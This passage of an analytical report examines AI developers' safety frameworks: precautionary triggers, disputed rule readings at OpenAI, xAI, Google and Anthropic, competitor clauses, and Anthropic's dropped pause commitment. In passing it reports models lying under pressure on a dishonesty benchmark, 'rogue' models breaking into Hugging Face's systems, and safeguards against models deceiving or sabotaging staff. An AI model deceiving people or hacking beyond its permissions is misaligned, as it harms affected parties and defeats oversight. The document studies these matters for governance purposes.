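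People who want AI to slow down can fairly complain that delaying progress by two or three days is not much. But by the same estimate, if the next model turns out to have needed no extra protection, the world will have lost only those few days, though Anthropic will have lost up to six weeks against its rivals. The length of the delay also doesn't show how much the precaution helped, because the delay was supposed to make one model safer and harder to steal, and the forecast doesn't measure either.

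### What Anthropic says it gained

Anthropic credits its policy with making it build better safeguards. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it developed increasingly accurate classifiers, and it says it did so "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It also says requiring the safeguards for release made their importance clear to its large and growing staff.

The fall in refusals and computing costs fits that account. A company that has to run a safeguard every day has a strong reason to make it cheaper, and complaints from real users show where it goes wrong. If so, part of the cost of a precautionary trigger is an investment, and the cost of the first few months overstates the cost in later years.

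However, Anthropic is judging its own policy, and nobody can observe what it would have built without one. Its researchers were already working on the classifiers before Opus 4 triggered the policy. Anthropic might have finished them for commercial reasons alone, since a company whose model helped someone make a biological weapon would face ruin. "Reasonable" also doesn't specify an amount of money. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, a claim that is similarly hard to check.

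A reasonable cost at one level does not imply a reasonable cost at the next. Anthropic warned that protecting a model against the most capable governments might be impossible for one company, citing a report in which the research organization RAND called that standard of security "currently not possible". A precautionary trigger for safeguards that nobody can build amounts to an indefinite halt, so a false rejection would stop the developer indefinitely instead of making it pay for safeguards a few months early.

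### Alarms that outsiders have no reason to believe

When a model crossed one of its thresholds, Anthropic planned to apply safeguards itself. It also hoped to use the evidence to persuade rivals and governments to act, but this mostly didn't happen. Anthropic could apply its own safeguards while it was still uncertain, but it found that the same uncertainty made "a weak external case" for others to act.

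The 100-system example shows why. With the cut-off at 0, a rejection raises the chance that a system is unsafe from 20 percent to 33 percent. A developer who considers a false acceptance 30 times as bad as a false rejection has ample reason to add safeguards at that level, but a government that considers the two mistakes equally bad would act only if the chance were above 50 percent. They can disagree about what to do even if both fully accept the evidence. The more strongly a test favors rejection, the weaker each rejection is as evidence that a system is unsafe, and the less likely it is to persuade people who don't share the developer's view of the losses.

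Repeated alarms could make this worse. Outsiders usually can't check the evidence, and they can't tell from a quiet year afterwards whether the alarm was justified. They may also suspect the company of advertising, because a warning that its model might be too powerful makes the company look good.

There is little direct evidence that precautionary triggers have reduced public trust. Anthropic attributed governments' limited response to the political climate as well as to its own ambiguous results, and governments might have done just as little if the results had been clearer. In September 2026, a few days after the American and Chinese presidents agreed to share information on AI dangers, Condon reported that President Trump still thought fears about AI were overblown. By then he had evidence from the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which was much more concrete than a threshold that a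 model might have crossed.

A developer could protect its credibility by distinguishing risks it cannot rule out, which are a reason to adopt safeguards itself, from risks it has demonstrated, which are a reason for everyone to adopt them. It would then have to announce when a risk moved from the first category to the second or turned out to be a false alarm.

### Counting the false rejections

Such announcements are rare, so nobody can yet calculate what share of precautionary triggers were false rejections. For Opus 4, there is weak evidence both for and against a false rejection. In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*. A company that assumes this about every new model will be wrong about each one that falls below that level, without having to find out which ones they are.

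One case was resolved. In August 2026, OpenAI applied stricter controls to its Astra model because the model might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1 that it had, so the alarm was correct by the company's own judgment. One resolved case is far too few to estimate how often such alarms are correct, and it is probably not typical, since it is easier to confirm that a model can break into well-protected systems than to prove that it can't help anyone make a weapon.

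Most of the cost figures also come from the companies that bear the costs. They have reason to exaggerate the costs, because a large sacrifice makes them look responsible, and reason to understate them to investors. They also choose when to report. In August, Anthropic was saying that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web. Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had paused some training for several weeks.

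Developers could fill some of these gaps fairly easily. Anthropic can already measure how often its classifiers are wrong by monitoring past conversations, so it could publish separate error rates for biologists and for everyone else. Decisions about whole models are harder to evaluate, but a stored model does not change, so Anthropic could retest Opus 4 in a few years with better methods and a larger trial, and report whether the safeguards of May 2025 had been necessary.

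## Disputed readings and exemptions in AI safety frameworks

A developer can avoid implementing a safeguard by deciding that the rule requiring it does not apply to a particular model. Critics have accused OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic of getting around their own rules in this or similar ways. Most of these critics want stricter rules for AI, so their accounts need checking against the frameworks, and at least one critic misread the text.

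### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by carrying out entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but could not rule it out because the model had reached the preset scores on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. The company therefore applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

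Some results suggest that this may have been a false rejection. OpenAI had kept the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because it was not consistent enough. On the test OpenAI used for consistency, the new model succeeded 90 percent of the time and the old one 87 percent. With three attempts at each of 34 challenges, that gap is about three successes, which could easily be luck. The new model improved more clearly on simulated networks, where it completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios and its predecessor completed eight. But it solved none of the challenges in a more realistic set from Irregular, an outside security lab.

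OpenAI tuned its monitor to miss as few dangerous exchanges as possible, which also affected users. On deliberately difficult examples, about three quarters of the answers it flagged were false alarms.

The dispute was about safeguards OpenAI did not apply. The framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025 lists requirements for a model that is High in cybersecurity. These include protecting against misuse by outsiders before release, and having "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before large-scale use inside the company, in case the model itself deceives staff or sabotages their work. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that such monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use.

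OpenAI wrote in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only when High hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this autonomy.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. Since January 2026, a California law called SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, so a breach could also be illegal. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.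 The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Calvin in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*.

The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column describing the risk, but the requirement beside it has no such condition, which favors the critics. Two other passages partly support OpenAI. One links long-range autonomy to a misalignment report, though only as a "potential response". The other, in an appendix, lets OpenAI meet the misalignment standard by showing that a model cannot act autonomously.

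The best evidence that the wording was ambiguous comes from a reviewer who had no wish to help OpenAI and wrote before anyone had a release that depended on the interpretation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a mostly critical review written when the framework was new, concluded that High cybersecurity ability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards. A footnote added that the safeguards might apply only to models with long-range autonomy and that "it's not clear".

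Even under OpenAI's reading, its evidence fell short. Under the appendix, tests of long-range autonomy should show that the model "cannot act autonomously" in the way the company fears. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests of this and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy on these substitutes and that internal experts agreed. But a model's failure to demonstrate an ability is much weaker evidence than a test showing that it lacks the ability.

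OpenAI treated uncertainty about the model's hacking ability as a reason to add safeguards, but treated uncertainty about the same model's autonomy as a reason to leave them out. Mowshowitz argues that if OpenAI couldn't rule out long-range autonomy, it should have assumed the model had it.

The text leaves some doubt about whether autonomy was a condition, but OpenAI probably fell short either way. Its best remaining defense is that the appendix calls its examples illustrative, so expert judgment might count as enough evidence. That reading would make the misalignment requirement very easy to satisfy.

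No earlier OpenAI model had reached High in cybersecurity, so there is no past case to show whether OpenAI reinterpreted the rule. It may always have meant what it said in February. The timing still counts against it, because it had ten months to clarify the rule and did so in the same document that announced the release. By then, the stricter reading would have required more safeguards or limits on its own staff's use of the model.

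It is unclear whether SB 53 will discourage such readings. California's attorney general would not say whether an investigation was under way. Mowshowitz doubts that a fine of a few million dollars would delay a release by even a day. He also points out that OpenAI could be punished under the law for making a fairly specific commitment and then being open about not meeting it.

Companies can respond by promising less. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which describes the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a separate, thinner framework to comply with SB 53 shortly before the law took effect, while its more detailed policy remained voluntary.

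### xAI's limit on dishonest answers

Unlike OpenAI's requirement, which depended on the meaning of a phrase, xAI's set a numerical threshold. In a framework dated August 20, xAI (2025) made deployment conditional on "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a benchmark that asks a model the same question neutrally and under pressure to lie. In one example, a model playing a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo has to say whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model has lied if its answer differs from the one it gives when asked neutrally.

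About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, which gave dishonest answers 71.9 percent of the time on MASK. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI considered the model low-risk because its dangerous abilities were weaker than those of Grok 4, the company's main model. xAI said the MASK results did "not currently pose serious concerns" because it did not expect the model to be widely used as a general assistant.

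The article objects that the limit had no exception for weaker models or particular uses. Gallagher adds that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when it acts on its own, as coding models do. The scope argument also fits poorly with xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which describes the model as working through "the same conversational assistant paradigm as Grok 4".

These objections are right about the sentence that sets the limit. However, the last section of the framework allows exceptions when the expected benefits of a particular "type of release" outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. A coding model could count as a type of release, but xAI's example was giving a dangerous hacking model to trusted parties because it would help defenders more than attackers. In the passages quoted, xAI argued that Grok Code Fast 1 posed little risk, not that its benefits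 outweighed the risk.

Grok Code Fast 1 plainly failed the criterion, and xAI released it anyway. It is less clear whether the release broke the framework, because the exception is so broad that almost any release could qualify. This exempts one model, but repeated exemptions would erode the limit. When xAI (2025) revised the framework in December, it kept the sentence setting the limit word for word, though it could have restricted the limit to general assistants if it had meant that.

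Two other models scored just under the limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives a dishonesty rate of 47 percent for that model, and Gallagher gives 49 percent for Grok 4.1 Thinking. (She calls this an "honesty rate", but her comparison with the limit makes sense only if it measures dishonesty.) Two scores are far too few to show the kind of bunching found in Gujarat, where false reporting put many auditors' readings just below a legal limit. xAI may simply have set its limit near the level its models already reached.

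xAI could also fairly easily lower a model's MASK score without making the model much more trustworthy. Its models run with standing instructions not to deceive users, which may make them more honest or may mostly help them on questions that resemble the benchmark. Testing the same models under kinds of pressure that xAI had not seen could show which is true.

A 50 percent limit on lying is hardly biased toward rejection. Evasions and refusals count as neither lies nor honest answers, so a model could pass while seldom telling the truth. Grok 2, an older model, lied in 63 percent of cases and gave honest answers in only 14 percent. The article also argues that lying under pressure has almost nothing to do with whether a model would pursue dangerous goals of its own. If so, rejecting Grok Code Fast 1 might well have been a false rejection, and the exemption may have done no harm.

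The case shows that a company can waive even a lenient criterion within days of adopting it, but it is not evidence that the company would have been more likely to waive a stricter one.

### Google's updated Deep Think

On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons more before it answers. Google's framework, as quoted by Gallagher, requires new evaluations if an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated Deep Think scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

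When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a second question, the spokesperson added that Google had also evaluated the update further and found it safe enough to release. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out the following week with separate safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. Mowshowitz also criticized Google for launching the update without discussing safety.

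The comparison of scores is a little unfair, because a model should score higher when it reasons for longer. The previous version of Deep Think would be a better baseline. But the rule as quoted applies to a material increase in performance whatever its cause, and users got the higher performance regardless of the underlying model. It is hard to see why such a large jump would not qualify.

The wording is less helpful in deciding whether Google broke the rule. The passage Gallagher quotes requires Google to evaluate an updated model, which Google said it did. Publishing the results is a separate matter. The more serious charge, that Google first pointed to an evaluation of a different model, depends on Gallagher's inference from the timing of the next release. That inference is plausible, but a one-week gap between the launches does not prove it.

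Google could resolve the dispute by saying which model Deep Think was running on and when the company ran the additional evaluations. Without the evaluation dates, outsiders can't tell whether Google evaluated the update before launch or only after someone asked.

### Two charges against Anthropic

Critics sometimes get the wording wrong too. Under Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, a model would count as ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. In a 2024 report, Anthropic called success on half of a suite of five tasks a "yellow line", meaning an early warning. A critic accused the company of quietly downgrading a binding threshold.

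Others then reread the policy's appendix, where Anthropic described the five tasks as examples and placeholders that it would probably replace. The binding threshold seemed to apply to a whole class of tasks that would each take an expert roughly two to eight hours, while the yellow line applied only to the five. The critic accepted this reading in October 2024, withdrew the charge and apologized.

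Anthropic was partly to blame for the confusion. It later acknowledged that the old policy could be read as requiring an amendment before the company replaced the placeholder tasks. Whether an amendment was required made no practical difference, because the policy's threshold had not changed and no model had crossed it.

The argument did expose a weakness in the test. An early warning should go off before a model reaches the real threshold, but the five tasks appeared to be as hard as those that defined it. A model that can do 60 percent of all such tasks is over the threshold, yet about 32 percent of the time it would complete fewer than three of five randomly chosen tasks and fail to trigger the warning. To provide a safety buffer, the test would need easier tasks or a lower passing score.

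In May 2025, shortly before activating ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended the text of its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees able to reach the systems that handle a model's weights. Critics objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it.

Amending the policy did not violate it. The change weakened the standard, but it may also have corrected it, since stopping a determined insider is much harder than stopping most outside thieves, and the earlier standard may have required more than the risk justified.

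But the change came at an awkward time for Anthropic, which was about to release a model that would benefit from it. It was still small compared with the changes in the third version of the policy, in 2026.

### When OpenAI chose the stricter reading

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, critics asked whether the models had reached Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

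Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had reached Critical, but he conceded that the flaws they had exploited might not cover all severity levels (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*). That doubt matters only for the part of the definition about finding flaws. The part about new kinds of attack depends on whether the attack was novel enough and the target well enough defended, and the framework's wording gives no test for either. OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether the models met the standard.

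The incident also weakened OpenAI's position in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, which looks a lot like long-range autonomy. Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were this time, since OpenAI could no longer say that a lack of long-range autonomy excused it. The incident doesn't prove a breach, because the requirement covers large-scale internal use and the incident happened during a test. It also doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, was autonomous enough to need the safeguards.

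OpenAI said in August that Astra, another unreleased model, might be Critical in cybersecurity, and confirmed it on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework at the time of the August announcement, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

For a Critical model, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 version described safeguards only for High models, so at first there was no Critical standard. On a strict reading, all development of Astra would have to stop until OpenAI wrote one.

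The training pauses that OpenAI announced in August were only a partial halt, though many research projects involving Astra or cybersecurity also had to wait until they met a tougher security standard. This arguably satisfied the framework at the time, because OpenAI had said only that Astra might be Critical. The framework required extra safeguards during development, but no halt, for a model that OpenAI only expected to reach that level.

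The September designation triggered the stricter rule. But OpenAI could end or avoid a halt by specifying safeguards that it considered good enough, and the framework didn't require outside approval. OpenAI was training its most capable models on September 20, when a different incident led it to pause, so the designation had stopped its frontier training only briefly, if at all. Whether OpenAI complied therefore depends largely on how good its new safeguards were, and the old text contains no standard for judging them.

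OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the framework when it announced that Astra might have reached that level. Writing the standard in advance would have been better, because a company that already has a Critical model knows what it would lose under each possible rule.

Even so, this case shows that companies don't always resolve ambiguity in their own favor. The definition of Critical was at least as open to argument as the sentence about misalignment safeguards. OpenAI had a strong financial reason to argue that Astra did not meet it, and the text gave that argument some support. Instead, OpenAI applied stricter controls while still unsure and then chose the more demanding classification.

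There are less flattering explanations for OpenAI's decision to classify Astra as Critical. After the Hugging Face incident, few people would have believed OpenAI if it had classified an even more worrying model as only High. The designation also signaled to customers that Astra was extraordinarily capable. And since OpenAI was free to define the safeguards, calling the model Critical may have restricted it less than the word suggests. The case shows that a company can choose the stricter reading, but it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do without public scrutiny.

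### Which cases become public

We can't infer from these disputes how often developers bend their rules. METR's comparison of frontier safety policies covers twelve companies, and all the cases here come from four of them. The Midas Project runs a public dashboard of violations and changes to safety policies, but people have much less reason to list the releases that followed the rules. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI applied its High cybersecurity safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). If it had dropped those safeguards after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, critics would have had another violation to report.

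The public record can also make compliance look better than it is, because outsiders can check only what a company reveals. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began with a note that OpenAI published, and the one over Grok Code Fast 1 began with a score that xAI published. Critics have less evidence when a company reports no score. A second criterion in xAI's framework required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI didn't say whether Grok Code Fast 1 had met it, and the article that attacked the MASK result at length mentioned this omission only in a brief addition.

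A fairer count would start from model releases instead of complaints. Researchers could pick a random sample of releases, list everything each company's framework required on the release date, and ask several readers to judge independently whether the company had done it. They should separately count the requirements that can't be checked from public documents. The readers' disagreements about what the words meant would also measure how much room the framework leaves for a convenient reading.

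## Criteria that depend on rivals, and Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment

A developer that holds back a dangerous model may lose ground to a rival that releases one just as dangerous. Several AI companies have therefore written competitor clauses into their frameworks, which can exempt them from their own criteria if a rival is less careful. Anthropic's framework had a narrow clause of this kind from the start. In February 2026 the company went much further and withdrew its commitment to pause if it could not make its models safe enough, arguing that one company's restraint does little good if the others don't pause.

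### What the clauses allow

By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks. At least six of them took competitors' models into account, openly or by implication, in deciding how much protection their own models needed, according to Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. Anthropic and OpenAI explained themselves most fully:

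| | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the clause applies | A "clearly bad actor" is so reckless that global catastrophe is likely and imminent, and AI would help to stop it | Another developer has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | Another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this |
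| What the company may do | Loosen its restrictions | Lower the safeguards it requires | Lower the safeguards it requires in that area of risk |
| What it must do in return | Consult government authorities | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate | Keep overall risk from rising meaningfully, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share information to show it |

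Anthropic's first clause was for an extreme emergency, but the second covers a situation much closer to ordinary competition, so the 2024 amendment made the policy's safeguards easier to set aside. When METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, it suggested that a company using such a clause should tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's promise to acknowledge the overall level of risk is weaker.

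OpenAI requires better evidence and sets a minimum level of protection, but that minimum depends on how protective the rival is. If a rival blocked 10 percent of dangerous requests, OpenAI could stay "more protective" by blocking 11 percent, and only the condition about overall risk could rule that out.

Meta's threshold includes the comparison, counting a model as critical only if the feared harm would not happen without "this particular model". Read literally, this rule means the second company to reach a dangerous ability never crosses the threshold, though Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies it.

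### Why matching a careless rival can add risk

The case for these clauses rests on Worley's argument that rejecting a dangerous system achieves little if an equally dangerous one takes its place. To use a clause properly, a company has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards won't add much to the total risk. Williams and colleagues think it could easily get all three wrong. Anthropic couldn't be sure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, so it would be unlikely to do better with a rival's model. Companies also keep some safeguards secret, which makes a rival look more careless than it is. A company that benefits from judging its rival reckless is also likely to err in that direction.

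Even with perfect information, total risk stays the same only under fairly demanding conditions. For misuse, attackers would have to know about the rival's weaker model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues doubt all three conditions. The risk of accidents, such as bad medical advice, grows with the number of people using poorly protected models. The risk of losing control of an AI grows with the number of such models. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one of six escapes is almost 6 percent.

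Small concessions can accumulate too. If ten companies in turn each accept a 5 percent increase in total risk as negligible, the total rises by 63 percent. And because each company compares itself with the least careful one, a single defector can lead all the others to loosen their safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that no airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

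This analysis describes what could happen, and Anthropic said in February 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Clauses that depend on rivals also make sense in some cases. If anyone can download a well-known model that is just as capable and has no safeguards, refusing a request that model would answer protects hardly anyone. A clause limited to such cases would be much easier to defend than one that depends on guesses about a rival's unpublished work.

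### What Anthropic gave up

Until February 24, 2026, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, another GovAI analysis, by Williams and Freund, explains that this promise implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that commitment. The company argued that if it paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

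| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If a model needs safeguards that aren't ready | Pause, unless the competitor clause applies | Publish an assessment of the risk and the reasons for going ahead |
| Protection against theft by governments | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Effect of rivals | Start with strong safeguards and perhaps lower them if rivals don't match them | Start with weaker ones and raise them if rivals do, or if Anthropic is clearly ahead |
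| Future safety work | Standards for higher levels, mostly undefined | A public "roadmap" of goals that are not binding |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. It also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing risks that other developers already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve the report.

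The new policy still obliges Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also wait if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own protections fall short of theirs. Neither duty applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. Under the old policy, Anthropic could use a careless rival as an excuse not to delay only if it did so publicly, but it no longer needs an excuse.

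Later amendments strengthened the policy in some ways and weakened it in others. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and its delay to pretraining in November showed that it would sometimes do so. It also gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. But in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reduced the guaranteed readership of fully unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic had earlier counted on the wider readership to notice if the public version left out something important.

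### Karnofsky's argument for the change

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he began pressing for the change in February 2025, a month after joining Anthropic full time. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic had no plausible way to meet the requirements for its next thresholds in time. Protecting its models against state-backed attackers would have meant pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting its work so much that the effect was similar.
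2. Declaring that a model had crossed one of those thresholds could therefore do the company enormous damage. The public would gain little, because rivals would continue and the evidence would be too ambiguous to move governments.
3. The people assessing the models knew this. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track.
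4. When staff consider a requirement unreasonable, they tend to satisfy its letter instead of its spirit.

He concluded that Anthropic would assess risk more honestly and choose its safety work more sensibly if finding a danger did not require it to stop.

Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. He describes a temptation, and his account doesn't show that the old rule ever caused a false acceptance. He also has reasons to defend the change, since he works for Anthropic, led the drafting of the new policy and is married to the company's president. His admission of such pressure is more believable because it is awkward for a company insider to make, but it also helps his case for the new policy.

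Karnofsky gives security as an example of misdirected effort. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave its systems. He thinks those limits were a fairly good bet, but he worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack.

The more a company loses by declaring that a threshold has been crossed, the more reason it has to hide the crossing. Suppose a declaration would cost $10 billion in lost business, and getting caught hiding the crossing would cost $20 billion. A company that cares only about money will hide it unless the chance of getting caught is above 50 percent. If a declaration costs only $1 billion, that chance has to be only above 5 percent. Karnofsky's remedy is to lower the cost of declaring, but this also weakens the declaration's effect, because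 the $9 billion saved was the cost of actually holding the model back.

### Outside judges and unreachable requirements

Many critics accept that the pressure was real but want outside judges instead of softer rules. In the calculation above, honesty is the better policy even with the full $10 billion penalty if an evaluator would discover 60 percent of hidden crossings. The Gujarat experiment, in which auditors reported far more violations once plants no longer chose and paid them, supports this view.

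Anthropic answers that hardly anyone is ready to do external reviews. Version 3.0 requires a full one only when a report covers a model that could dramatically accelerate research and the report leaves out important information. Karnofsky says that even finding a disinterested reviewer is difficult, because many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits most likely to act as reviewers. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could do more to help create suitable organizations, for example by committing to work with them.

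Outside judges would not make the requirements easier to meet, however. An honest evaluator would have declared the threshold crossed, and Anthropic would have had to pause, use its competitor clause or rewrite the policy. Critics reply that this was the purpose of the rule. They argue that a commitment to stop matters only when a company can't make its model safe in time, so the difficulty of the safeguards is a reason to keep the commitment.

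The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether a pause by one company would do any good. Williams and Freund think it would have credibly signaled that the danger was serious and might have moved others to act. Karnofsky thinks that in the current political climate people would have dismissed it as alarmism and rivals would have used it to raise money and recruit staff. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances but doubts that anyone can specify them in advance. Nobody has tested either prediction with a long pause. The halts that developers announced in 2026 lasted weeks, and most followed incidents that gave outsiders evidence of danger apart from the halt itself.

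Critics can also argue that a company could follow the letter of the new policy but not its spirit by publishing empty reports and goals. Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the text requires the documents to be good. He relies on employees to take the work seriously and on outsiders to compare companies' reports. That may work at Anthropic, but it offers little protection at a company that has neither the staff nor the interest to do it well.

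### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics object most angrily that people had relied on the commitment. One recalls more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees said the policy bound the company, and others say people chose jobs partly because of it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving this impression, but says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom, or of plans that depended on the commitment.

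Defenders of the change reply that the commitment was always conditional. This is technically true, because every version had some kind of competitor clause and Anthropic could amend the policy at any time. But the 2023 clause covered only an extreme emergency, so for the first year the commitment was close to unconditional. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the previous policy had applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". If the company understood its policy that way, outsiders had good reason to as well.

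A company can break a promise and still be right to change course. Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to the new policy, but came to prefer it after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment and later invoked the competitor clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They thought being honest about the limits was better than keeping a rule that nobody would follow.

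This argument is strong if Anthropic was never going to pause, which Williams and Freund already thought likely. The rule would then have given outsiders false assurance, much like the Nimrod's safety case. But a company can make a rule unrealistic by announcing that it won't comply, and the old commitment at least made it more embarrassing for Anthropic to go ahead without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies, many of which modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will copy the weaker commitments without the extra transparency.

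The timing partly favors Anthropic. It changed a general rule in public before any model had crossed the higher thresholds, whereas the FDA changed its approach to aducanumab after the drug had run into trouble. But Anthropic expected to fail the test it was changing, because its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years and the company saw no way to have the safeguards ready.

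### Whether softer consequences brought franker reports

If Karnofsky's argument is right, Anthropic's reports should have become more candid since February 2026, because declaring that a threshold has been crossed no longer commits the company to a pause. Outsiders can partly check whether they have.

The first Risk Report is weak evidence either way, because an honest company could have made the methodological mistakes that METR (2026) identified. METR reviewed the report's discussion of automated research in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR thought was too small and too crudely worded to reveal much about risk.

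In the second report, its *Risk Report* (2026) from August, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded its own verdict from February, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Karnofsky would predict such a damaging admission. But the new policy also requires Anthropic to report when its practices depart from the safeguards it has described, and this requirement may explain the admission instead.

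Anthropic was less frank in the same report about the speed of research. In the published version, it wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The published wording is literally accurate, but it omits how close the estimate was to 2 and how uncertain Anthropic was about it.

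In its November 5 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR also published an estimate of the acceleration, after its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and examining internal data, without taking payment from the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's main capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If one treats that interval as a rough probability distribution, the chance that the rate had at least doubled was around 40 percent. Including models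 from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. The evidence therefore didn't firmly establish whether the rate had doubled. Because it included data from after July, it also can't settle what was true when the August report was written.

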